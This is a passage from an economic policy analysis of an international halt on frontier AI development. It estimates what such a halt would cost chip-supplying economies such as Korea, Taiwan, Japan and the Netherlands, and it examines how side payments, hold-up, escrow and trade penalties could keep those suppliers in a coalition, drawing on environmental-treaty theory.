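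Taiwan exported $758.3 billion of goods in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PIB del 13,28 % en 2026* (2026). TSMC's sales equal about a fifth of those exports. Much of the rest consists of servers and other electronics from companies such as Foxconn, the world's largest server assembler. Export totals overstate what Taiwan earns from servers because the servers contain Korean memory and other imported parts.

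Taiwan's government expects the economy to grow by 13.28 percent in 2026, the fastest rate in almost half a century, and by 6.51 percent in 2027, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's economy expected to grow at its fastest rate* (2026). Unlike Korea's boom, Taiwan's shows clearly in real GDP, because the island is making many more chips and servers as well as charging more for some of them. The statistics office expects real exports to rise by 24 percent in 2026. A halt would therefore reduce output, and probably jobs, more directly in Taiwan than in Korea.

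Taiwan's statisticians list stricter American rules on AI among the uncertainties in their forecast, along with export controls, tariffs and financing costs, according to Wagner's *Taiwan erwartet durch KI-Boom stärkstes Wachstum seit fast 50 Jahren* (2026). They also note that large customers have secured future production through multi-year supply agreements. But an analyst at the broker eToro said in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if AI laboratories slowed the development of new models and the biggest buyers paced their spending.

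Both views may be right, because supply agreements protect the output of existing factories better than they protect plans for new ones. TSMC expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026 and has nearly 25 building projects under way, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). It plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and another five or six abroad. Analysts expect it to spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. If a halt came next year, TSMC could forgo machines it had not yet ordered, but it would have more difficulty selling half-finished buildings.

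Smartphone chips could replace only part of the lost revenue. To make up for losing half its high-performance computing revenue, TSMC would have to increase its smartphone revenue by about 160 percent, and people don't buy phones often enough to support that increase.

Taiwan also has a security stake in its chip industry. Many people there believe that its chip factories help protect it from a Chinese attack, because the United States would defend a supplier it cannot replace and China would hesitate to destroy one it also needs. They call this the silicon shield. Sceptics answer that Beijing's claim to Taiwan is far older than TSMC, and that a government willing to fight a war over sovereignty might accept a chip shortage. They also note that the shield is weakening as TSMC expands in the United States. Its second factory in Arizona should begin production in the third quarter of 2027,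 and it has sent a team to look at sites in Texas.

A halt could weaken the shield further by making advanced chips less important to Washington. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would at least keep Taiwan's factories running, whereas Krueger's plan would remove the most valuable ones. Taiwan would also be joining an arrangement run jointly by the United States, which protects it, and China, which threatens it. If the shield is real, its loss would be very hard to price, and money from the coalition would be a poor substitute.

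### Japan and the Netherlands

Japan has several important suppliers but a much larger and more varied economy. In the year to March 2025, according to their accounts, Tokyo Electron sold about 2.4 trillion yen of chipmaking equipment, Advantest 0.8 trillion yen of test equipment and Kioxia 1.7 trillion yen of flash memory. That comes to 4.9 trillion yen, or about 0.8 percent of Japan's GDP. Their sales have grown since then, and not all of them depend on AI. Even if their combined sales had tripled and all came from AI, they would equal only about 2.4 percent of GDP.

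A halt would affect SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, through the value of its holdings rather than through exports. It held about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025 and owns most of Arm, a British company whose processor designs are used in phones and data centres. Losses at Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker, could also reach Korea, because SK Hynix has invested in Kioxia and promised its own shareholders most of the gains.

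Almost all of the Dutch losses would fall on ASML. The company expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, equal to nearly 4 percent of Dutch GDP. In the third quarter it sold 17 extreme-ultraviolet machines for €4.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), a much faster pace than the forty or so a year it used to build. Taiwan took 32 percent of its equipment sales, Korea 31 percent, China 23 percent and the United States 13 percent. ASML would therefore lose most of its orders because of decisions made in Taiwan and Korea, and its revenue would depend on how the coalition treated TSMC and the Korean memory makers.

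The sales figure overstates the Dutch loss in some respects. ASML buys its lenses from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany, so part of the loss from each cancelled order would fall there. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, which cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines and uses older models largely for ordinary chips. Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter, or 28 percent of revenue, and much of that work would continue as long as customers kept their factories running.

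The remaining loss is concentrated around Eindhoven. ASML has its headquarters in nearby Veldhoven, and local engineering firms such as VDL make many of its parts. A loss of 2 or 3 percent of Dutch GDP could mean a severe recession in the region. Most of those suppliers have no other customer of ASML's size, and they make components to ASML's specifications that nobody else wants.

ASML's large order backlog might not protect it from an indefinite halt. The company ended 2025 with orders worth about €39 billion, close to ten months of sales at the 2026 rate. It doesn't expect to meet all demand in 2027 or 2028, and some customers have asked about delivery in 2029 and 2030, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). If one chipmaker cancelled a machine, another would normally take it. But this demand comes mostly from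 plans to expand, and ASML's chief executive says customers have raised their forecasts mainly because of their views on the "size and duration" of AI investment. An indefinite halt would change both, so every customer might want to withdraw in the same month.

### Cloud providers and the states that host them

The money reaching all these suppliers comes largely from four American companies. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July.

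A halt would let these companies cut that spending, which makes their position different from a chipmaker's. Their losses would come from what they had already built or promised to pay for. Oracle, a smaller cloud provider, disclosed in December 2025 that it had committed to another $248 billion of leases, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity. Most of the leases last 15 to 19 years, and Oracle would owe the rent even if an AI developer stopped paying Oracle. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion in contracted future business. These contracts delay a loss, as the Anthropic deals do, but they make the provider's income depend on one or two young companies that are still losing money.

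Lenders are exposed as well. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) reports an IMF official's warning in October that if AI earned less than investors hoped, shares would lose value, borrowers might struggle to service their debts, and promised revenue might never arrive. A halt could have the same effects, though a provider with many business customers could rent out some of its idle chips at a lower price.

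Several other states have bet on hosting data centres, including Malaysia, Ireland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A halt would come at a bad time for the two Gulf states, since war has already pushed both into recession. Korea is also building data centres. In June its government announced three large projects in chips, data centres and AI for machines, with at least $947 billion of investment, and in late November the GS conglomerate broke ground on a data-centre complex that could cost up to $90 billion. Korea sold only memory when Carnegie counted the world's clusters in 2025, but it could soon lose on its data centres too.

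### The exposures side by side

The shares in this table use rough estimates of 2026 GDP: $2.2 trillion for Korea, $1.05 trillion for Taiwan, $1.35 trillion for the Netherlands and $32 trillion for the United States. The shares compare gross sales or spending with GDP, which counts only value added, so they are a better guide to relative exposure than to likely losses.

| Economy | AI-related revenue, annual rate | Share of GDP | How fast losses would arrive | What other buyers could absorb |
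|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | $756 billion (all chip exports, so an upper bound) | About 34% | Prices within months, contracted volumes over several years | Most of the memory, at much lower prices |
| Taiwan | $127 billion (TSMC's high-performance computing, without servers) | About 12% | A few quarters for chips, sooner for new factories | Some capacity, for phones and computers |
| Japan | $32 billion (all sales of three companies in the year to March 2025) | About 0.8% | Equipment orders first | Flash memory more easily than equipment |
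| Netherlands | $40 billion (ASML's sales outside China, an upper bound) | About 3% | Slowly if customers keep their orders, abruptly if they cancel together | Very little, apart from servicing |
| US cloud providers | $725 billion (planned capital spending of four companies, not revenue) | About 2.3% | Last, as tenants' contracts end or fail | Much of the idle computing, for inference |

Korea and Taiwan are in a different position from the others. The Dutch and Japanese governments could probably compensate their own companies, but the sums for Korea are large relative to its national budget. Korea's exposure also depends heavily on prices. If volumes stayed at November's level but prices halved, it would fall from 34 percent of GDP to 17 percent.

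### What official forecasters expect from an AI downturn

The Bank of Korea has published two estimates of how weaker AI spending would affect the country. It gave the milder one in an October reply to a member of parliament. According to Reuters' *Bank of Korea warns country's chip exports could fall*, the bank estimated that if large American technology firms slowed their spending in 2027, Korean chip exports would be $50 billion to $100 billion lower than forecast and economic growth about 0.4 percentage points lower. The scenario assumed that Korean chip prices would fall by 10 percent. At November's pace of exports, that price drop alone would reduce exports by about $76 billion, so the scenario seems to involve little or no fall in the number of chips sold.

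In November the Bank of Korea published a harsher scenario that combines delays to AI investment, tighter finance and more memory from Chinese factories. Memory prices are 15 percent lower in 2027 and 51 percent lower in 2028. Growth is 3.4 percent instead of 4.1 percent in 2027, and 2.1 percent instead of 3.0 percent in 2028, as 홍 reports in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"* (2026). Exports stay above $1 trillion in 2027 and come to about $900 billion in 2028, and the bank presents the overall outcome as fairly good news.

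Korea's loss is much larger when measured by income, so a coalition that looked only at growth figures would badly underestimate it. Korea was on course to export about $1.17 trillion of goods in 2026, so a fall to $900 billion would be a drop of nearly a quarter. If memory makes up four-fifths of chip exports, a 51 percent price cut at November's volumes would cost Korea about $26 billion a month. That is more than $300 billion a year, or around 14 percent of GDP, in a scenario where GDP ends only about 1.6 percent below the forecast. The calculation is rough because the bank's forecast for 2028 may already include somewhat lower prices.

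These forecasts also change quickly. The Bank of Korea raised its 2027 growth forecast from 2.9 percent in October to 4.1 percent by the end of November. According to The Korea Times' *BOK estimates S. Korea's potential growth rate at 2.4% for 2026-2028* (2026), the bank puts sustainable growth at only 2.4 percent and says it cannot tell whether the recent improvement will last beyond 2028, because so much of it comes from chip exports and related investment. Some of the income lost to a halt might therefore have disappeared anyway.

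In October, the IMF modelled a global downturn in which disappointment over productivity or profits makes AI investment and share prices fall sharply. By 2028, world output is 1.1 percent lower and American output 1.8 percent lower. IMF officials did not expect this to cause a global recession. The IMF's chief economist also warned of weaker trade, since trade in AI goods grew 29 percent between 2023 and 2025 while world trade as a whole grew 8.3 percent.

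### How a downturn differs from a halt

In both institutions' scenarios, investment falls because AI earns too little or becomes too hard to finance. Customers who won't pay for AI don't need inference chips either. But a halt could come while customers were eager to buy AI. Inference might then use many of the chips no longer needed for training, so the scenarios may overstate this part of the losses. Taiwan's statistics office already names inference and AI agents as sources of growing demand for computing.

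The Bank of Korea's outlook is probably too optimistic about recovery to apply to a halt, because it treats the spread of AI as irreversible and expects AI's long-term growth to cushion the fall in memory demand. In that case, a memory maker can keep its engineers, finish its factories and wait for demand to return. SK Hynix, with 98.7 trillion won of net cash in September, could wait a long time. Under an indefinite halt, however, it would have no upturn in training demand to wait for, and the draft agreement would also restrict the research that normally prepares a chipmaker for the next boom.

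The bank says this boom rests on expectations of future AI growth that have not yet been met. A treaty that ruled out more capable models would undercut those expectations, and could do so on the day it was signed, long before inspections began.

Chinese supply is harder to judge. The November scenario includes an expansion by Chinese memory makers, which a halt would not cause. A coalition that included China would presumably limit production of AI chips there too, but it would have little reason to limit ordinary memory. As Korean companies moved capacity from HBM back to ordinary memory, they would compete with Chinese makers.

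The November scenario looks too mild for Korea under an indefinite halt on the draft agreement's terms, and too harsh under Plan A, which lets computing keep growing. It is almost no use for estimating Dutch losses, because memory makers still have chips to sell when prices halve, whereas ASML earns nothing if nobody orders its machines.

### The United States as payer and loser

The United States would be the obvious country to ask for money, because it would lead the coalition, it has the largest economy, and its companies are the suppliers' biggest customers. But it would probably also lose more than any other country in absolute terms. A 1.8 percent loss, as in the IMF's scenario, would take nearly $580 billion a year from its GDP of about $32 trillion. That is almost twice the Korean income loss calculated from the Bank of Korea's scenario, although the comparison is only approximate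 because the scenarios differ. American households and pension funds would also lose wealth as the shares of Nvidia and the cloud providers fell.

As a share of GDP, the order reverses, with Korea losing around 14 percent and the United States under 2 percent. A president would find this harder to explain to Congress than to an economist, because he would be asking for money for foreign chipmakers, one of which earned an 80 percent margin last quarter, while American companies were laying off staff.

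Some of the money would come from what Americans stopped spending. High memory prices move income from American cloud companies to Korean shareholders and workers, so when those prices fall, part of Korea's loss is an American saving. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports the IMF's view that AI investment supports American growth, but that its large share of imported equipment offsets the effect. A fall in that investment would also reduce imports, so foreign suppliers would bear some of the damage that would otherwise fall on American GDP.

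If the four largest companies cut their planned spending by a third, they would spend about $240 billion less a year. The government could not simply give that sum to Korea, because it belongs to private companies, some of it would have been borrowed, and the companies would need part of it to cover rent on empty buildings. The Treasury would have to raise a tax just as its receipts from profits and share sales were falling. The United States could afford to pay, but it would be least willing to when the suppliers most needed the money.

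Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand are smaller suppliers of AI hardware, and the IMF has raised its growth forecasts for them partly for that reason. They cannot block a halt as the Netherlands could, but they could ask why a richer country such as Korea or Taiwan received compensation for the same kind of loss.

### Skills and Chinese competition

A chipmaker's lead consists largely of what its engineers learn by running each new process and fixing what goes wrong. TSMC plans to start mass production with its next major process, A14, in 2028 and says that more customers are helping to develop it than helped with the current one. If a treaty stopped that work, the company would keep its patents and machines, but some engineers would leave and the rest would get less practice at the hardest problems. Restarting after ten years would be much harder than restarting after one. Cash paid to shareholders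 during the halt would not preserve the engineers' skills, although money for their wages and permitted research might.

Korea is particularly worried about competition from China. The Bank of Korea explains that in earlier booms, the leading memory makers responded to the threat of new competitors by producing more, which limited the rise in prices. This time prices have kept rising even as supply has grown, and Chinese manufacturers are entering the market.

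A halt could help the new Chinese memory makers even if China obeyed it fully. Limits on research into better AI chips mostly restrain the leading companies, while a company several years behind can still learn to make what its rivals make today. Lower memory prices would hurt the Chinese firms too, and some might fail, but Korean companies could not count on that because Beijing has supported its chip industry through losses before.

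The draft agreement would add a more direct risk, because China could use its veto over equipment sales to block the delivery of a Dutch machine to a Korean factory that competes with Chinese ones. Korea would find it difficult to prove whether China had a sound safety reason for doing so. Korea might well care more about removing that veto than about a somewhat larger payment.

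## How large a payment has to be to keep a country in the coalition

A state joins an agreement only if it is at least as well off inside as outside, a condition economists call the participation constraint. Better terms help meet this condition, so they can replace some of the cash. If the coalition dropped China's veto over equipment sales, for example, membership would cost Korea less, and Korea could accept a smaller payment. The economist Michael Hoel applied the condition to pollution treaties in *International Environment Conventions* (1992). He pointed out that the plan with the greatest total benefit may leave some countries worse off than they would be with no treaty, and that such a plan is not feasible without side payments.

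### The participation constraint

A supplier state joins a halt if

T ≥ C − ΔB.

T is the payment a state receives, and C is its loss. ΔB is what the state gains because its membership makes the halt more likely to hold. ΔB equals the rise in the chance of success multiplied by the value the state puts on a working halt.

Suppose a state would lose 100 and values a working halt at 150. If its joining raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6, ΔB is 0.4 × 150 = 60, so it needs a payment of at least 40. If the other members together value success at 1,000, they gain 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 when the state joins. Any payment between 40 and 400 therefore leaves both sides better off. The formula doesn't determine where in that range they will settle, but if they split the difference, the payment is 220.

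A state with the same loss that valued a working halt at 250 or more would join without payment. If the original state's joining raised the chance of success by only 0.05, it would need a payment of 92.5, but the other members would gain only 50, so it would not be worth paying.

The value a government puts on a halt is the hardest quantity to establish. A coalition can estimate C from accounts and trade statistics, but how much a cabinet fears superintelligence is a matter of opinion, and a badly frightened cabinet has a reason to hide its fear. In the example, a government that pretended to see no benefit in a halt could ask for 100 instead of 40. A coalition that reimbursed losses would pay this extra 60 to everyone, but it would have nothing to gain from arguing about how worried the Korean government is.

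### Hold-up

Now suppose the halt needs two identical suppliers. The chance of success is 0.6 if both join and stays at 0.2 if either refuses. Each supplier still needs a payment of only 40, provided the other joins, and the remaining members still gain 400. Those members could pay both suppliers the minimum and have 320 left.

But if one supplier settles for 40, the other can demand as much as 360, because the payers would rather pay that than lose the halt. If both suppliers reason this way and demand 360, the total is 720, far more than the 400 available, so the negotiations could fail even though a deal exists that would benefit everyone. Economists call it hold-up when a party uses its indispensability to demand more than its own loss.

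The problem grows with the number of indispensable suppliers. In the table, each supplier needs 40 and the payers have at most 400 to spend.

| Suppliers needed | Total of minimum payments | Most that one supplier could demand | Total if all demand that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 80 | 360 | 720 |
| 4 | 160 | 280 | 1,120 |
| 10 | 400 | 40 | 400 |

With ten suppliers, the minimum payments use up the whole budget. An eleventh would make the halt unaffordable even if nobody bargained hard.

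Suppliers also risk joining alone. In the example with two suppliers, a supplier that joined alone would lose 100 and gain nothing. The coalition can remove this risk by making every promise depend on the whole deal going through. Lazrak and Zhang (2023) study a similar arrangement, in which committee members voting on a reform make each other irrevocable promises of money that depend on the result. A treaty could likewise take effect only after all the necessary suppliers had ratified it, but that clause would also give each of those suppliers a veto and a reason to sign last.

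A rule of equal pay for equal losses would limit how much a supplier could gain by holding out. Two identical suppliers would have to receive the same amount, so neither could receive more than 200, and demanding 360 would be pointless. The payers would have to refuse any bonus for the last signature, which is difficult when that signature is worth 400 to them.

The structure of the chip industry makes hold-up somewhat less severe than the table suggests. AI chips require processors, memory and lithography machines, so a coalition can deny them to outsiders by blocking any one of the three, provided every rival maker of it complies. If Taiwan and the Netherlands have already joined, Korean memory is of limited use to an outsider that cannot get good processors. Korea could still help a country that had stockpiled processors or was learning to make its own, so its signature would be worth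 something, but less than if the coalition could not block outsiders without it.

Suppose that either supplier alone can raise the chance of success to 0.5, and that both together raise it to 0.6. Once one has joined, the other adds only 0.1. Joining then brings the second supplier a benefit of only 15, so it needs a payment of at least 85, and the payers would give at most 100. The bargaining range has almost disappeared, and the minimum payment has more than doubled because this supplier would get most of the benefit of the halt without joining. It is therefore tempted to free-ride, whereas an indispensable supplier is tempted to hold out for more money.

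### Free-riding and commitment

Most research on side payments concerns free-riding on environmental treaties. A small model shows why free-riding is such a problem. Suppose that each unit of pollution avoided anywhere in the world is worth 1 to every country, and that cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. In a treaty with n members, each counts the benefit to all members and so cuts n units.

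*Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) models a treaty that no more than three identical countries will sign, however many share the problem. In a simplified version of the model, each member of a four-country treaty cuts 4 units. A country that leaves cuts only 1, which saves it 7.5. The other three then cut 3 units each, so the four countries' total cut falls from 16 to 10, which costs the leaver 6. It therefore gains 1.5 by leaving. In a three-country treaty, the saving and the harm are both 4, so leaving brings no gain.

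The three members could easily afford to pay a fourth country to join, since it would lose 1.5 by joining and each of them would gain 2.5. But once the fourth had joined, each of the original three would want to leave, because leaving would gain it the same 1.5 and also let it stop paying. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, conclude that transfers paid from the members' own gains can expand a treaty, even to every country, but only with some form of commitment.

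Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that the result follows almost trivially from assuming that some countries are committed. He adds, as Carraro and Siniscalco had, that the assumption does not fit a theory of self-enforcing treaties.

The need for commitment is weaker in a halt. The United States and China would be its natural core, and neither could free-ride on the other, because the halt would end if either resumed frontier training. A supplier whose departure would end the halt also could not leave and still benefit from it. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) finds that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation depends heavily on the problem: even three are too many for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others.

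These pollution models consider the money a country saves by leaving a treaty. They leave out the hope of building superintelligence first, which might also tempt a country to leave a halt. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks nobody can stop it in time. Paying Korea and Taiwan would make the United States or China less likely to do this only by making chips harder to obtain afterwards.

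Some of the money can come from countries outside the coalition. *Members, Joiners, Free-Riders, Supporters* (Ansink and Withagen, 2016) models a treaty in which some countries stay outside but pay the members, which attracts others to join. These supporters pay only if the money enlarges the coalition and leaves them better off. In the model, their payments increase the size of stable coalitions and benefit everyone, including the remaining free-riders. The model assumes identical countries, and Ansink and Withagen knew of no environmental treaty that outsiders had supported in this way. They cite peacekeeping as a comparable case, since some countries send troops and others send money. A rich country with few chips might be willing to support a halt on the same terms.

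### How payment can discourage volunteers

Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, give the most serious warning against side payments. In their model, all countries have the same production and suffer the same harm from each unit of pollution. A country that refuses to sign also suffers harm unrelated to pollution, such as a damaged reputation or exclusion from trade deals, and this harm grows with the number of signatories. The signatories can pay the others to pollute less, paying each just enough to leave it no worse off.

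Hoel and Schneider find that fewer countries sign if such payments are possible. A signatory takes on a share of the bill for everyone else, while a country that stays out has its costs covered. Their numerical example gives these results:

| Countries in the world | Signatories if payments are impossible | Signatories if payments are possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 14 | 3 |
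| 100 | 54 | 3 |

Payments can also increase pollution. In one case with 20 countries, the ideal treaty would cut pollution by 60 percent, from 20 units to 8. Pollution falls to about 13.9 units without payments but only to about 17.7 with them. The payments persuade outsiders to do more, but they also cause 11 countries to stop volunteering.

Hoel and Schneider caution against drawing policy advice from one example. In their model, countries decide only once, and the result depends on how the stigma of staying out rises with membership, an assumption Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge consider critical. But the effect could be stronger in practice, because the model assumes the same stigma whether or not the treaty offers money to countries that stay out, and such an offer might reduce it.

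An AI halt would need perhaps four or five supplier states, so the row for eight countries may be more relevant than the row for 100. The payments discussed here would also go only to suppliers that join. A version of the problem remains, though, because a government that would have joined for nothing may wait if it sees a more reluctant neighbour being paid. Suppose a supplier has a loss of 100 and values a working halt at 300. Its own benefit from joining is 120, so it needs no payment, but it might still ask why it should accept less than a country that cares less about the halt. Equal pay for equal losses removes the reward for reluctance, but it also means paying some states that would have joined anyway.

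### Unequal countries

Payments work better when countries differ, because some want the treaty much more than others and can afford to pay the others to join. In *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001), Scott Barrett argued that strong inequality between countries lets side payments sustain far more cooperation. According to Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, this is because some countries would clearly never sign a treaty without payments, so offering them money cannot discourage them from joining unpaid. Fujita replies in *A comment on "International Cooperation for Sale"* (2006) that Barrett's solution requires a condition that usually does not hold.

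Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge use a model with two types of country to test whether payments can hold a pollution treaty together. If the countries differ only in what it costs them to cut pollution, payments can sustain a treaty of only two members. If they differ in how much they suffer from pollution, a larger difference allows a larger treaty. One badly affected country can pay four others to cooperate if it suffers about six times as much as each of them. If two badly affected countries pay, the same four countries join only if each payer suffers more than 32 times as much as each of them. The payers are tempted to free-ride on each other, and three or more payers cannot sustain a treaty at all.

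Both results arise because a member can leave and still benefit from what the rest do. An indispensable supplier can't, so the results are less discouraging than they seem for a halt with two leading powers and four suppliers. Nor do they show that payments can do little for Korea or Taiwan, which differ from other countries largely in what a halt costs them. For example, a payer might value a halt at only 150, the same as the supplier in the first example, but lose nothing from it. The supplier's joining is then worth 60 to the payer and the supplier needs 40, so they can make a deal although they differ only in cost.

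Dong, in *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries*, surveys the theory and finds that transfers do little for identical countries but often help unequal ones, though there is no general theorem. That seems a fair description of the field. The finding that payments are easier when some countries care more about the problem than others probably applies to a halt too, since a coalition that values success at 1,000 can offer much more than one that values it at 150.

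### Sharing rules

Later researchers asked how to divide a treaty's gains so that no member wants to leave. A sensible rule gives each member at least what it could get by leaving, then divides whatever remains. If the total gain cannot cover these minimums, no division will keep every member in. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge reach this condition and report that Eyckmans and Finus (2004) and Weikard (2005) do too.

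Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus, in *Optimal Transfers and Participation Decisions in International Environmental Agreements*, propose transfers funded partly by outside money and intended to make the best possible agreement self-enforcing. The design of the transfer rule matters. In a numerical exercise in *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, a London School of Economics working paper, three well-known sharing schemes fail to meet the standards of this literature. They include the Shapley value, which pays each member according to its average contribution to the coalitions it might join.

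In a halt with two indispensable suppliers, the Shapley value would at least satisfy everyone's participation constraint. After the minimum payments of 40 each, 320 remains. The payers and the two suppliers are equally necessary, so each gets a third of it, which brings each supplier's total to about 147. A rule that reimbursed losses would give each supplier 100. The extra 47 rewards a supplier for being indispensable, and a coalition might agree to pay it to end the argument.

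Well-designed payment rules cannot make every coalition stable. Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues, in *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, simulated climate treaties and found that a coalition of all countries was unstable even with an adequate set of transfers. Some smaller coalitions could be stable, but they achieved less. This matters less for an AI halt, because a small coalition that included the main suppliers could still restrict most of the world's AI chips.

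The payment needed to keep a country in the coalition depends largely on what the other members would do if it left. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) compares two concepts of stability. In one, the remaining members carry on together, which makes leaving attractive. In the other, the coalition breaks up, so a country that leaves loses the benefits of cooperation. The second is more optimistic about members staying, and it is closer to what would happen if a halt lost an indispensable supplier. It would be the wrong concept to use for Japan if the halt could survive without Japan.

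### Keeping promises over time

The examples so far assume a single payment, but a halt could last for decades, and either side could break its promise during that time. If the first example is spread over ten years, ignoring interest, the supplier loses 10 in sales and gains 6 from the halt each year, so it needs a payment of 4 a year.

If the payers hand over all 40 at the start, the supplier has no financial reason to stay, because it could leave the next day, keep the money and be better off by 4 a year. Ansink and Withagen call this the opportunity to "take the money and run" and point out that models of treaties usually assume it away. If the payers promise all 40 at the end, the supplier bears the risk, because the payers will already have had ten years of a halt and may find reasons not to pay.

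Annual instalments limit what either side can gain by cheating to about one year's worth. The supplier gets 4, or preferably a little more, after inspectors confirm that it has complied for the year. Instalments don't fully solve the problem, because governments change and legislatures vote on budgets every year. Finus notes that a large backlog of unpaid contributions has built up under environmental protocols that provide for transfers. Lazrak and Zhang assume that the promises made in their committee are irrevocable, but no parliament can bind its successors so tightly.

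Escrow offers more protection. The payers deposit money with a third party, which pays the supplier if it complies and refunds the payers if it does not. The right amount depends on how long the supplier would need to restart its business. If that takes three years, a deposit of 12 covers the instalments the supplier would miss in the meantime. The account's location also matters. A deposit in New York would do little to protect Korea if the American government were the one likely to default, because that government could freeze the account.

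A supplier needs escrow more when it has given up more of its leverage. A country that has kept its factories running under inspection can threaten to sell more chips if the money stops, but one that has dismantled them, as Krueger proposes, cannot, and should demand most of the payment in advance. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is an intermediate case. It leaves factories standing, but its withdrawal terms would not let Taiwan lawfully respond to a missed payment by leaving and resuming business as usual.

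Many agreements deal with such breaches through reciprocal suspension, which lets each side stop meeting its obligations while the other isn't meeting its own. *Incentives for International Environmental Cooperation*, a 1998 survey, lists this kind of strategy, in which cooperation depends on other countries' past behaviour, alongside transfers and sanctions. Reciprocal suspension is awkward for a halt, because a supplier that resumed unmonitored sales would endanger itself as well as the country that owed it money. A treaty could limit the supplier to a less dangerous response. For example, if a payment was more than six months late, the supplier might be allowed to exceed its production quota by a fixed amount, provided that the extra chips still went to monitored data centres.

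Someone would also have to decide whether a payment was late or an inspection had failed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that agreements exist to limit later bargaining, and that states will hesitate to sign one that leaves disputes to threats between leaders. A member of the project replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none, and invited better proposals. A loose deal may be good enough for the United States and China, which can threaten each other. It is less attractive to a supplier that has closed production lines in return for a promise, which should want the treaty to include the payment formula and a neutral arbitrator from the start.

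### Payments against trade penalties

The coalition could also make it more expensive to stay out. If a non-member faces a penalty P, such as a tariff, the participation constraint becomes

T ≥ C − ΔB − P.

In the first example, a penalty of 40 would bring the supplier in without any payment.

Penalties are cheaper than payments, which have to be made every year, because a threat that works costs nothing to carry out. They also avoid rewarding countries for being reluctant to join. Ansink and Withagen report that William Nordhaus, an economist who proposed a "climate club" in 2015, found that sanctions were necessary to stabilise large coalitions that made substantial emissions cuts. The MIRI team suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members and denying them chips, with wider sanctions and visa bans against countries that hold many chips and still refuse to join. The Montreal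 Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, combined trade restrictions with payments.

Some of these penalties would have little effect on suppliers. Taiwan would not worry much about losing access to chips it makes itself. A broader trade threat would be much more powerful, especially against Korea, which depends heavily on sales to the United States and China.

But a threat has to be credible. If Korea refused to join, the United States might hesitate to tax Korean goods, because the tariff would raise prices for American buyers and Korea might retaliate. Hoel and Schneider acknowledge that trade sanctions would probably hurt the countries imposing them and that their model ignores this. The Netherlands would be a particularly difficult target, because it belongs to the European Union's customs union and the other 26 members could retaliate with it.

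A penalty improves the payers' bargaining position only if it costs the supplier more than it costs the payers. In the first example, the two sides would meet halfway at 220 without a penalty. A penalty that costs the supplier 40 and the payers nothing changes the range of acceptable payments from 40–400 to 0–400, so the midpoint falls to 200. If the penalty also costs the payers 40, they will pay up to 440 to avoid imposing it, and the midpoint returns to 220.

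Penalties also require coordination. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a global problem produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A tariff is a much stronger threat if every major market imposes it than if only one does. Coordination is less of an obstacle with Korea, since two governments could do most of the damage, but they would have to keep agreeing on the penalty even when they were in dispute over other issues.

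A coerced member may also enforce the halt poorly. A supplier that joins only to avoid a penalty of 40 ends up 40 worse off than if the others had gone ahead without it and not penalized it, and 10 worse off than if nobody had proposed a halt. Its government would face angry exporters and voters, and its officials might not look very hard for illegal shipments. Inspections depend on local cooperation, so a coalition that saved money by threatening Korea might spend some of the savings on monitoring its compliance.

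Fairness can also be an argument against payment. *Side Payments or Exemptions*, a paper on climate treaties, argues that side payments can also help poorer countries, if those are the ones that need them to join. But the main chip suppliers are rich, and a taxpayer in a poorer member state could reasonably object to paying them.

Once a supplier depends on annual instalments, the coalition can punish a breach by withholding them. This threat is more credible than the threat of a tariff because carrying it out saves the payers money. It works only if the payers have been paying on time, and only while the instalments are worth more to the supplier than the sales it would make by cheating.

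## Which losses to count and whom to pay

The participation constraint uses a single number for a supplier's loss, but a finance ministry, a chipmaker and a trade union would each calculate a different one, and the largest could be several times the smallest.

### What counts as a loss

The supplier in the earlier example had revenue of 100 and lost 33 of it in a halt. Suppose that before the halt it spent 15 on materials and other purchases, 10 on wages and 15 on depreciation, the yearly cost of wear on its factories, which left an operating profit of 60. With a third fewer chips to make, it saved 5 on purchases and, after some layoffs, 3 on wages. Depreciation stayed at 15 because it still owned the factories.

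| Measure | Loss per year | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 33 | Everyone below, plus the firms that sold it materials |
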